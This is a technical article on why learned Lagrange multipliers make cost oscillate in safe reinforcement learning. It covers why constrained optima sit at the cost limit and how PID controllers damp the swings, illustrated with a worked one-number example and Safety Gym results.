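# Fixes for oscillating Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning, and whether they keep agents away from the cost limit

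## Why a learned penalty makes cost oscillate

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error under a limit on the harm it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions or probabilities of actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which rises whenever the agent does something undesirable, such as driving through a marked danger zone. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping average cost under a fixed limit.

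A popular way to keep cost within a limit is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and learn the multiple during training. The method is easy to add to almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, and cost usually ends up near the limit, but it tends to swing above and below the limit on the way there. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the benchmark environments they tried. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the instability as a broadly recognised challenge even for methods that learn only a single penalty weight.

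### The constrained problem

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP: a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and a cost whose expected total must stay under a limit. Write J(π) for the average total reward per episode under policy π, and J_C(π) for the expected cost, meaning the average total cost per episode. The problem is then

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

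where d, the cost limit, is a number that a person chooses. The difference d − J_C is the slack, which is positive when the policy is inside the limit and zero when it is exactly on it. (Theoretical papers often discount later rewards and costs; benchmark runs mostly use plain totals.) The constraint applies to an average. A policy with an expected cost of 25 satisfies a limit of 25 even if half of its episodes cost nothing and the other half cost 50.

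*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives two reasons not to fix a penalty in advance and subtract it from the reward. First, a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. Second, a fixed penalty does not account for safety during training, even if the final policy turns out well. If the designer sets a cost limit instead, they don't have to guess the penalty, but the algorithm still has to find the right one.

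In current practice, the policy is a neural network with parameters θ. Policy-gradient algorithms run the current policy for a batch of episodes, use the results to estimate which change in θ would raise the objective, and take a small step in that direction. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits how much each step can change the policy's action probabilities. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) restrains these changes in a similar way with less computation, by clipping the objective so that a large change in the probabilities brings no extra gain. Cost doesn't affect either algorithm's updates unless someone adds it to the objective.

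### Where the experiments take place

Most of the evidence on oscillation comes from a small family of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced the first of these tasks. It has a Point robot that turns and moves on a plane, a Car with two independently driven wheels, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot must reach a series of goals, press the correct buttons or push a box to a target while avoiding hazards (circles on the floor that it should not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a route.

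In Ray and colleagues' experiments, each time step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost and every other step adds 0. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so unsafe interactions are allowed in up to 2.5% of steps. A training batch for the Point and Car robots holds 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, so the average cost that the algorithm compares with the limit is a fairly noisy estimate.

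The successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), kept the three robots, added a racing car and an ant, and introduced velocity tasks, in which a robot gets more reward for moving faster but incurs a cost for its speed. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a separate software library from the same research group, implements dozens of algorithms on one code base. Its experiments use Safety-Gymnasium tasks, again with a target cost of 25. Plain PPO, which does not constrain cost, exceeded that target with an average cost per episode of about 56 for the Point robot on the easier goal task, 374 for the Car on the easier button task and 958 for the ant on the velocity task.

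These benchmarks can also hide oscillation. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety during training by the cost rate, which is total cost divided by total steps, but they concede that a run with high-amplitude swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one. The learned penalty looks good by their measures. Averaged over 18 environments, penalised PPO's violation at the end of training was 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's, but this average shows little about how cost changed during any single run.

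### The Lagrangian and its two updates

The learned penalty comes from a classical device in optimisation, the Lagrangian. It folds the constraint into the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(θ, λ) = J(π_θ) − λ (J_C(π_θ) − d)

The policy parameters should make L large and the multiplier should make it small. If cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L; if cost is below the limit, lowering λ does. Taking gradient steps on both gives the standard Lagrangian method:

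θ ← θ + η (∇J − λ ∇J_C)

λ ← (λ + K_I (J_C − d))₊

η and K_I are step sizes, and the subscript + means that negative results are set to zero. λ is the penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of cost. It rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls while cost is under it.

An example with a single number is useful here, because every remedy can later run on it. Let the policy be one number x. Think of it as speed: the faster the agent goes, the more it earns, up to a point, and the more trouble it gets into. Set

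reward = 8x − x²/2, cost = 10x, limit = 25.

Without the limit, the best choice is x = 8, where the slope of the reward, 8 − x, is zero and the cost is 80. The limit allows x to be at most 2.5, and reward is still rising there, so 2.5 is the constrained optimum. The Lagrangian is 8x − x²/2 − λ(10x − 25), and its slope in x is 8 − x − 10λ. This slope must be zero at x = 2.5, so 10λ = 5.5 and λ = 0.55.

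The example also shows why a fixed penalty is hard to choose. With λ held constant, the agent settles at x = 8 − 10λ. A weight of 0.5 gives a cost of 30, a weight of 0.6 gives a cost of 20, and only 0.55 gives 25. A designer who didn't know the reward and cost functions would have no way to pick 0.55.

### Why the multiplier lags behind cost

Applying the λ update repeatedly, and leaving aside the moments when λ sits at zero, gives

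λ after t updates = λ₀ + K_I × (sum of all past values of J_C − d).

So the multiplier depends on the sum of all the errors so far, and the latest error is only one term in it. Control engineers call this integral control. A controller adjusts some input, such as the power to a heater, to hold a measured quantity at a target, and an integral controller sets that input in proportion to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues read constrained reinforcement learning this way, with the multiplier as the input and the cost limit as the target. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same sum.

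The multiplier λ is a running sum, so it peaks later than cost does. Suppose K_I is 0.01, λ starts at zero, and cost over six updates is 35, 55, 45, 30, 25 and 15 against a limit of 25. λ is then 0.10, 0.40, 0.60, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.55. Cost peaks at the second update, but λ keeps growing until cost is back at the limit, because every update with cost above the limit adds to the sum. At the sixth update cost is 10 under the limit, yet λ is still higher than it was when cost peaked. The penalty is therefore too weak while cost is climbing, and it stays too strong after cost has come down, which pushes cost well below the limit. λ then falls until cost starts to climb again.

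In a steady oscillation, the delay is a quarter of a cycle, because the running sum of a sine wave is another sine wave shifted by 90 degrees. Stooke and colleagues plot this shift for the Doggo robot on the easier button task, with a cost limit of 200, where cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. They describe the pattern as typical of badly tuned integral controllers. Zhang and colleagues add that two factors specific to reinforcement learning make the problem worse. Each policy update changes how cost responds to the penalty, and the cost estimates are random.

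Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it does not help to replace the gradual update by setting λ to its best value at every step. For a fixed policy the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the minimising value is zero whenever cost is under the limit and the largest permitted value whenever it is over. An exact multiplier would therefore switch between no penalty and the maximum penalty each time cost crossed the limit. The gradual update avoids this switching but causes the lag.

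### The equation of a damped spring

A lag alone does not settle how large the swings are or whether they die out. Those depend on how the policy responds, and a second-order differential equation describes the two together. In 1988 Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, derived it for neural networks that had to minimise some quantity f(x) while satisfying a condition g(x) = 0. For safe reinforcement learning f is the reward with its sign reversed and g is J_C − d. With a dot for the rate of change over training time, and α for the rate of the multiplier, the two updates in continuous form are

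ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

Differentiating the first line gives ẍ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g)ẋ − λ̇∇g, and putting αg in place of λ̇ leaves, in the notation of Stooke and colleagues,

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The first term is inertia. The middle term is friction, because it opposes movement in proportion to speed. The last term is the spring force, which pulls the policy towards the limit from either side and gets stronger the further away the policy is. α sets the spring's stiffness. The multiplier update adds only stiffness, so all the friction comes from A, the curvature of the reward and cost functions.

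Platt and Barr used an energy argument to show when the oscillation dies out. The system's energy, ½|ẋ|² + ½αg², is the sum of a kinetic term and a spring-like potential term, and it changes at the rate −ẋᵀAẋ. If A is positive definite (the curvature opposes motion in every direction) and the variables stay bounded, the energy falls to zero and the system comes to rest on the constraint. Without curvature, nothing damps the motion and the oscillation continues forever. This case matters for tabular problems and for the argument in favour of augmented Lagrangians.

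They also noted that scaling up the constraint makes the state oscillate around it, and that scaling it up further makes the oscillation faster and the convergence slower. Systems other than learning agents oscillate too. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* reports a physical circuit built on the same method, whose measured voltages went into damped oscillation around the constraint once the constraint forces were stronger.

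### The one-number example in motion

For the example, f = x²/2 − 8x and g = 10x − 25. Let the multiplier rate be α = 0.01 and start from x = 0 and λ = 0. The updates are

ẋ = 8 − x − 10λ

λ̇ = 0.01 (10x − 25), with λ never below zero.

At first cost is under the limit, so λ stays at zero and the agent pursues reward as though the limit did not exist. The solution is x = 8(1 − e^(−t)), which reaches 2.5 at t = 0.37. At that moment x is still rising at a rate of 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 and the penalty is only beginning to grow. From then on the general equation becomes

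ẍ + ẋ + (x − 2.5) = 0.

The friction coefficient is 1, from the curvature of the reward, and the stiffness is α × 10² = 1. With s for the time since the crossing, the solution is

x = 2.5 + 6.35 e^(−s/2) sin(0.866 s).

The turning points of x come where tan(0.866 s) = √3. The first peak is at s = 1.21, where x = 2.5 + 5.5e^(−0.605) = 5.50 and cost is 55. The first dip comes half a cycle later, at s = 4.84, where x = 2.5 − 5.5e^(−2.418) = 2.01 and cost is 20.1. Rearranging the first update gives the multiplier, λ = (8 − x − ẋ)/10.

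| Time t | Event | Cost | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0 | 0 |
| 0.37 | Cost crosses the limit | 25 | 0 |
| 1.58 | Cost peaks | 55.0 | 0.25 |
| 2.79 | λ first reaches its final value | 41.4 | 0.55 |
| 4.00 | Cost returns to the limit; λ peaks | 25 | 0.64 |
| 5.21 | Cost reaches its lowest point | 20.1 | 0.60 |
| 8.84 | Cost peaks again | 25.8 | 0.54 |
| Later | At rest | 25 | 0.55 |

When cost is at its worst, the penalty is less than half of what it needs to be. When the penalty reaches the correct value, cost is still 41, so the sum goes on growing and λ overshoots in its turn. (The gap between the two peaks is a third of a cycle here, because the swings are shrinking; it would be a quarter if they were not.)

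Some violation is unavoidable under this rule. The multiplier has to climb from 0 to 0.55, it rises only while cost is above the limit, and each unit of excess held for one unit of time adds 0.01. Between the first crossing and the point where the system settles, the accumulated excess above the limit must therefore exceed the accumulated shortfall below it by 55, whatever the shape of the cost curve. Starting at the right multiplier does not prevent violation either. With x = 0 and λ = 0.55, the agent begins under the limit, λ falls to about 0.41 while x rises, and cost then rises to 32. Stooke and colleagues make the same point about real training, where a multiplier that happens to start at the right value can still drift away from it because each iteration only partly optimises the policy.

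Changing the multiplier rate reduces one problem but worsens another. At a quarter of the rate, α = 0.0025, cost no longer oscillates in the example, but it climbs to 65 and stays above 26 until about t = 13.5. At four times the original rate, cost peaks at about 45, then dips to 16 and oscillates more than twice as fast. Convergence proofs for the Lagrangian method have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier can mean many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect.

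Their own experiments instead tried faster multipliers. On Doggo's harder goal task, raising K_I made the swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but it also lowered reward. The example does not reproduce this shrinking of the swings. On the button task, they found that a fast multiplier jumped between its extremes, which is close to the on-off switching that Yu and colleagues derive for an exact multiplier. The policy was probably responding to something like the average of the fluctuating penalty. The example has exact gradients, one parameter and no noise, so it helps explain the mechanism but should not be used to predict the size of swings in a neural network.

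### The path and the resting point

All of these runs settle at a cost of 25, with a slack of zero. A method's resting point is the policy and multiplier at which its updates stop changing anything. In the standard Lagrangian method, a positive multiplier λ stops changing only when J_C − d is zero, so the rate α and the starting values affect the path but not the final cost. The exception is a limit higher than the cost the agent would reach without a penalty. With a limit of 100 in the example, λ would stay at zero and cost would settle at 80. When the limit does bind, the best permitted policy usually has a cost equal to the limit anyway, for reasons unrelated to oscillation.

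Damping here means making the swings die out faster without moving the point where they settle, so it leaves the agent at the cost limit. Other changes can move that point but barely affect the path to it. For example, replacing 25 with 20 in the λ update moves the settling point to x = 2 and λ = 0.6, where cost is 20, or 5 below the true limit, but cost still peaks at about 53 on the way.

Proposed fixes for oscillation include feedback controllers, quadratic penalties, switching rules, logarithmic barriers and safety budgets. Papers mostly present them as ways to make training safer. A fix can change how cost approaches its final level, the level itself, or both. If it changes only the approach, cost reaches the limit more smoothly and then stays there, which leaves no margin for noise in the cost estimate or for an unlucky episode. Each fix therefore has to be judged by where cost settles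 once the oscillation stops.

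## Why the best permitted policy usually sits at the limit

In the one-number example, the constrained optimum had a cost of exactly 25, which was the limit, and this had little to do with the numbers chosen. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for constrained Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. If at least one policy keeps to the limit, and every policy with the highest possible reward breaks it, then every constrained optimum has a cost J_C equal to the limit d.

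Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) had already proved a closely related result in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They call a problem "tempting" if some policy earns more reward than the best permitted one. If a problem is not tempting, the agent can maximise reward as if the limit did not exist.

### The proof by mixing

The proof takes a policy with slack and mixes in a little of a policy that earns more. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would not do, because actions change which states the agent reaches, so the rewards would not average in the same way. Fan and colleagues therefore average the policies' occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

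ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. ρ_π(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Total reward is a weighted sum of these shares,

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a)

and expected cost has the same form, with the cost of each step in place of its reward. Any weighted average of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy, and the reward and cost of that policy are the same weighted averages of the originals.

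Now suppose that a constrained optimum π* had slack. Let π_r be a policy with the highest reward of all, which by assumption costs more than d. Its reward must be strictly higher than that of π*. If the two were equal, π* would be a reward maximiser that keeps to the limit, and the assumption rules that out. Give π_r a weight w in the mix and π* the rest:

reward of the mix = (1 − w) J(π*) + w J(π_r)

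cost of the mix = (1 − w) J_C(π*) + w J_C(π_r)

The reward is higher than J(π*) for any positive w. The cost stays within the limit as long as

w ≤ (d − J_C(π*)) / (J_C(π_r) − J_C(π*))

and the right-hand side is positive because π* has slack. A small enough w therefore gives a permitted policy that earns more than π*, so π* was not the optimum after all.

In the one-number example, x = 2 has a cost of 20 and a reward of 14, while the unconstrained best, x = 8, has a cost of 80 and a reward of 32. A mix of the two can put a weight of at most 5/60, or one twelfth, on x = 8 without exceeding the cost limit of 25. At that weight, the mix gives a reward of 15.5. This is less than the 16.9 from the true optimum, x = 2.5, but more than the 14 from x = 2, which is enough to show that x = 2 is not the best permitted choice.

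Liu and colleagues obtain the same averages by having the agent flip a biased coin at the start of each episode to choose which of the two policies to follow until the end. This needs no occupancy measures, but the agent has to remember the result.

### The same fact seen from the multiplier

The standard Lagrangian method never mixes policies, but its multiplier leads to the same conclusion. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, study problems with continuous states and actions, as in the robot tasks. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy has positive slack. The best permitted reward then equals the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of the Lagrangian's maximum over policies. This equality is called strong duality. If λ* is the minimising multiplier and π* a constrained optimum,

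J(π*) = max over π of [J(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d)] ≥ J(π*) − λ*(J_C(π*) − d) ≥ J(π*)

The first inequality holds because π* is one of the policies in the maximum. The second holds because λ* is not negative and π* keeps to the limit. The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too, and

λ* (J_C(π*) − d) = 0

This condition, called complementary slackness, means that at least one of the multiplier λ* and the slack is zero at the optimum. If λ* were zero, π* would maximise reward alone and still stay within the cost limit. Fan and colleagues' assumption rules this out, so λ* is positive and the slack is zero.

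The one-number example fits this condition, since λ is positive at a limit of 25 and zero at the looser limit of 100. At a limit of exactly 80, both λ and the slack are zero. The multiplier also measures how much the best reward would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. Raising the limit from 25 to 26 would add about 0.55.

When the constraint is active at the optimum, a method that reaches the optimum therefore ends at the limit, however smoothly it converges. To end below the limit, training has to solve a different problem or stop short of the optimum.

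### Where the premises fail

The theorem does not apply if the limit is loose enough for a reward maximiser to satisfy it, and steering towards the limit can then lower the reward. Fan and colleagues' algorithm adds a term to each policy update that raises cost when the policy is under the limit and lowers cost when the policy is over it. With a limit of 100 in the example, this term would push x from 8 to 10 and cut the reward from 32 to 30. The multiplier implied at x = 10 is −0.2, which is negative because reward would rise if cost fell.

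A constraint can also be active but have little effect on reward. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) tested their agent with several cost budgets and found that the budget made little difference to reward in most of Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks. In the ant task, their agent earned more reward than the baselines at almost no cost, although plain PPO far exceeds the limit there. The best policy for that task may still use all 25 units of allowed cost, but a policy that uses none loses very little reward. In the navigation tasks, a larger budget clearly increased reward.

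Fan and colleagues show that their result carries over to any policy class (the set of policies that a given network can represent) that can achieve the true constrained optimum. A weaker class may have its best permitted policy inside the limit. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and that as speed increases, reward peaks where cost is 10, then dips, and exceeds that peak only once cost is past 25. An agent that must pick one speed does best at a cost of 10, with a slack of 15. Choosing at random between a slow speed and a fast one could earn more within the limit, but the class does not contain that policy. Liu and colleagues suggest that such randomization is usually unnecessary, because the achievable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set in most environments. Connectedness guarantees that some policy has a cost of exactly d, but as the example shows, that policy may not be the best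 one.

Paternain and colleagues show that if the policy class can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of ε in every state, the loss from solving the problem through its multiplier is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. They acknowledge that most neural policies cannot match every policy, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. In their test, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding an unsafe bridge. Grouping the grid squares into coarser blocks widened the gap between the constrained optimum and the multiplier's solution, and with very coarse blocks the agent failed to learn the task. Once such a gap exists, the chain of equalities behind complementary slackness no longer holds, so the optimum can lie below the cost limit.

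Even with a rich policy class, the theorem covers only the global optimum, and gradient training can stop at a local one. If reward peaks at a cost of 10, dips, and then climbs above that peak at the limit of 25, the best permitted policy sits at the limit, but an agent that starts slowly may stop at 10. The reward gradient is zero there and λ has fallen to zero, so neither the policy nor λ changes.

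Fan and colleagues also work out when an agent inside the limit could gain by spending more. Take a step along the cost gradient that uses up a fraction β of the slack. To first order, the reward changes by

β × slack × ⟨∇J, ∇J_C⟩ / ‖∇J_C‖²

where the angle brackets are the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. At x = 2 in the example, spending half of the slack of 5 should add 1.5 to the reward, and it actually adds 1.47. If the gradients are at right angles, the step gains nothing to first order. If they oppose each other, as they might for a robot that loses time whenever it hits something, extra cost lowers the reward. Fan and colleagues conclude that "not every interior policy incurs a reward loss". The formula holds only for small amounts of slack, so it cannot rule out a better policy further away.

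Slack may also be temporary. In the example, a run that ended during the dip after the first overshoot would seem to have slack. Final costs alone don't identify the cause of the slack. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports final costs of 7.1 and 4.8 for its Lagrangian variant on the Hopper and Swimmer robots, against a limit of 25. These could reflect local optima, unfinished training or a limit that barely matters.

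### Three meanings of staying off the limit

A claim that a method keeps an agent off the limit may be about training, the final average or single episodes. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) likewise distinguish safety during training from safety after convergence, and limits on an average from almost-sure constraints, which must hold in every episode.

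The measure for training is the violation rate over epochs, where an epoch is one round of collecting data and updating the policy. Belouadah and colleagues count the share of epochs with an average cost above d, but only after the first 30% of training, so their figure can miss the first and largest overshoot. The measure for the final average is final slack, which is the slack of the trained policy. The measure for single episodes is the violation rate over episodes, which is the share of the trained policy's episodes that cost more than d.

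Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Its average cost is exactly 25, so it satisfies the limit with no slack, even though one episode in ten has a cost of ten times the limit. A policy with a cost of 25 in every episode has the same average and never exceeds the limit. The coin flip in the proof can produce the first policy by giving a weight of 0.1 to a reckless policy and 0.9 to a very cautious one. Moghimi and Ávila Pires criticise average constraints because an optimal policy may mix rare catastrophes with overcautious behaviour the rest of the time.

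Even without oscillation, an agent that kept the 0-or-250 policy fixed would appear to violate the limit in about 35% of epochs because of sampling noise. The training measure is the average cost of a batch of 30 episodes, which exceeds 25 whenever four or more of them cost 250.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires measured the difference between average cost and the cost of individual episodes for the Car robot on the easier goal task, with a budget of 25. For each method, they trained five agents and ran each one for 1,000 episodes. Two of their methods limit the average cost, and the other two penalise only the part of an episode's cost above the budget.

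| Method | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the average, trained for many budgets | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Limit on the average, plain Lagrangian | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Penalty on the excess, trained for many budgets | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Penalty on the excess, trained for one budget | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The plain Lagrangian agent had a slack of 5.8 and still broke the budget in more than a quarter of its episodes, by 23 on average. Final slack only weakly limits the violation rate over episodes. Because costs are never negative, the share of episodes with a cost of 25 or more cannot exceed J_C/25. An average cost of 11.0 therefore allows a rate of up to 44%, far above the 9.4% in the table.

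An almost-sure constraint instead limits the cost of every episode. If that limit is 25, the average cost must be below 25 unless every episode costs exactly 25. Wachi and colleagues note that such constraints usually lead to greater safety and lower reward.

### Wasted reward or protection

Fan and colleagues treat unused budget mainly as reward the agent could have earned. They track the absolute difference between cost and limit throughout training, and count a smaller difference as better use of the budget. On the one task they tried, their algorithm stayed closer to the limit and earned more reward than CRPO, a method that switches between reward and cost updates. But their measure ignores whether the cost is above or below the limit, so an agent with an average cost of 27 scores better than one with an average of 20, although only the second is within the limit.

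Liu and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from almost the same theorem. They argue that an optimal policy is vulnerable because it sits on the boundary, where any increase in cost violates the constraint. Errors in the cost estimate are one reason to keep some distance from the limit. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the average of 30 episodes has a standard deviation of about 5.5. With no slack, the measured average would be above the limit in about half of all batches. If the errors are roughly normal, this falls to about 16% with a slack of 5.5 and about 2% with a slack of 11.

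Keeping the average cost below the limit gives less protection when conditions change. Liu and colleagues trained agents whose average cost was close to zero, then slightly altered what the agents observed. In a task that rewards a car for driving fast between two boundaries, the average cost was 0.16 with accurate observations. It rose to 184 when an adversary chose the errors to maximise cost, but only to 3.7 under a weaker attack that tried to change the agent's actions in risky states. The original policy was not robust despite its low average cost, because small observation errors could still make it fast and unsafe. Training against the cost-maximising adversary kept cost at about zero even under attack, but reduced reward in normal conditions by roughly 10%.

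The right amount of slack also depends on what the limit d represents. If whoever set d already allowed for errors, more slack mostly reduces reward. But an agent at the limit has no margin for error if d marks the point where harm becomes unacceptable. The benchmarks can't show how much slack is needed, because their limit of 25 is a convention and nothing in the simulator changes when the cost exceeds it.

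## Feedback controllers on the multiplier

Control engineers usually correct the lag of a purely integral controller by using a PID controller. It keeps the integral term and adds a proportional term, which follows the current error, and a derivative term, which follows the error's rate of change. Stooke and colleagues applied this controller to the Lagrange multiplier in 2020. As far as they knew, earlier methods had updated a learned multiplier using only the constraint's value, not its rate of change.

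### The rule line by line

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm takes the measured cost J_C and computes

Δ = J_C − d

∂ = (J_C − previous J_C)₊

I ← (I + Δ)₊

λ = (K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)₊

Δ is the current error. The proportional term K_P Δ raises the penalty at the first update with cost above the limit, and starts to lower it once cost is back under the limit. I is the running sum from the standard method. Setting negative values of I to zero prevents a delay after a long period under the limit, when a large negative sum would otherwise have to rise to zero before it could add to the penalty.

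The derivative term raises the penalty when cost is rising, even below the limit, but does not lower it when cost is falling. The last line applies the projection to the whole sum, so below the limit, where K_P Δ is negative, K_P Δ can cancel the derivative term. The derivative term therefore acts mainly near the limit or when cost is climbing fast. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard Lagrangian method.

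Stooke and colleagues also rescale the policy's gradient to

(∇J − λ∇J_C) / (1 + λ)

because a large λ would otherwise produce a very large step. The reward gradient now has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost gradient a weight of λ/(1 + λ), and the two add up to 1. At λ = 9, for example, they are 10% and 90%. The standard baseline in their experiments has the same rescaling, so it doesn't explain the differences between the methods.

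### Where the extra friction comes from

In continuous form, the proportional term adds the rate of change of the constraint to the multiplier update:

λ̇ = αg + βġ

where β plays the part of K_P. The policy update still gives ẍ = −Aẋ − λ̇∇g, as in the damped-spring equation. By the chain rule ġ = ∇gᵀẋ, and substituting both gives

ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = 0

The spring force is unchanged, but the friction has a new part, β∇g∇gᵀ. For any direction of motion v, vᵀ∇g∇gᵀv = (∇g·v)², which is never negative, so the new term can only add friction. It opposes motion that changes cost and leaves other motion alone. In Platt and Barr's energy argument, the energy now falls at the rate ẋᵀAẋ + βġ². Swings in cost therefore die out even when the reward and cost functions have no curvature, the case in which the standard method oscillates forever. (Quadratic penalties add similar friction by changing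 the policy's objective.)

The derivative term works more like extra mass. If cost is linear in the policy parameters, a term γġ in the multiplier gives

(1 + γ∇g∇gᵀ)ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0

while cost is rising, with 1 standing for the identity matrix. A heavier weight takes longer to get moving but is also harder to stop. Stooke and colleagues describe derivative control as predictive, but warn that it may be prone to instability.

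### The one-number example with a proportional term

In the example, ∇g is 10, so a proportional gain of K_P raises the friction from 1 to 1 + 100K_P. λ is still zero below the limit, so x again crosses 2.5 at t = 0.37 with a speed of 5.5, and the runs differ only after that.

| K_P | K_I | Peak cost | Lowest cost afterwards | Within 1 of the limit from | Total excess above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
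| 0 | 0.01 | 55.0 | 20.1 | t = 7.1 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 45.2 | 25 | t = 6.1 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 29.8 | 25 | t = 18.1 | 55 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 38.9 | 16.6 | t = 6.0 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 29.3 | 25 | t = 2.2 | 5.5 |

All five runs settle at a cost of 25. With K_P = 0.01, the proportional term is just strong enough to prevent any dip below the limit. With K_P = 0.1, the peak is much lower, but cost takes a long time to come down. The total excess is the same in both runs because the integral term must still supply the whole final penalty of 0.55, which at K_I = 0.01 requires a total excess of 55. Adding the proportional term without raising K_I therefore mostly spreads the violation over a longer period. The term helps more when K_I is also raised. At K_I = 0.1, cost swings between 39 and 17 under the standard method, whereas with the proportional term it peaks at 29 and never dips below the limit,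 and the total excess is only 5.5.

A derivative term slows the agent's approach to the limit. With K_D = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, the agent moves at one eleventh of its former speed while below the limit, so it crosses at t = 4.1 instead of 0.37. Cost then peaks at 38. A run stopped at t = 4 would end within the limit only because the agent had not yet reached it.

### Why the resting point does not move

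Suppose K_I is positive and the updates no longer change anything. Cost is then constant, so the derivative term is zero. The sum I is also constant, which leaves two cases.

If I is positive, it stays constant only when Δ = 0, so J_C = d. The proportional term is then also zero, and λ = K_I I. The policy stops changing where ∇J = λ∇J_C, because dividing the gradient by 1 + λ does not change where it is zero. The standard method has the same fixed-point conditions, and they do not depend on K_P or K_D.

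If I is zero, Δ must be zero or negative. Every term in λ is then zero or negative, so λ = 0. The policy has stopped at a point where the reward gradient is zero and the cost is within the limit. This happens when the limit is too loose to affect the policy, or when the policy is at a local optimum.

When the cost limit d binds and the agent isn't stuck at a local optimum, a PID controller brings cost to d and holds it there. Stooke and colleagues intend this, describing the limit as "a setpoint which the system should maintain".

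Without the integral term, cost settles above the limit. A purely proportional penalty is positive only while cost exceeds d, so maintaining it requires a permanent violation. In the example, a proportional gain of 0.1 alone leaves cost at 30, and a gain of 0.01 leaves it at 52.5. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term to remove violations at convergence.

Some modified controllers lose this property. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) addresses the integral's rapid growth when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. It replaces the sum with a weighted average, I ← I + w(Δ − I), where w sets how fast old errors fade. The average stops changing when I = Δ, even if Δ is not zero. The steady-state penalty is then (K_P + K_I)Δ, which is proportional control, so when the constraint is active, the cost settles above the limit by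 an amount that depends on the gains.

The proof also concerns the cost that the multiplier receives, which may differ from the true cost. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, considers driving the multiplier from a cost critic, a network trained to predict cost, instead of from measured cost. The integral removes the error in the signal it receives but not the critic's bias, so a critic that overestimates cost by 3 would leave true cost 3 below the limit, and one that underestimates it by 3 would leave it 3 above.

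### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues built their controller on PPO. Each update used about 13,000 time steps, or roughly 13 episodes, so the cost estimates were noisy. They smoothed the proportional and derivative signals with moving averages and took the derivative over 15 updates rather than one.

Their main demonstration used Doggo on the easier button task with cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. With K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, both cost and reward oscillated. Adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits. Cost then followed the set limit, as the resting-point argument predicts.

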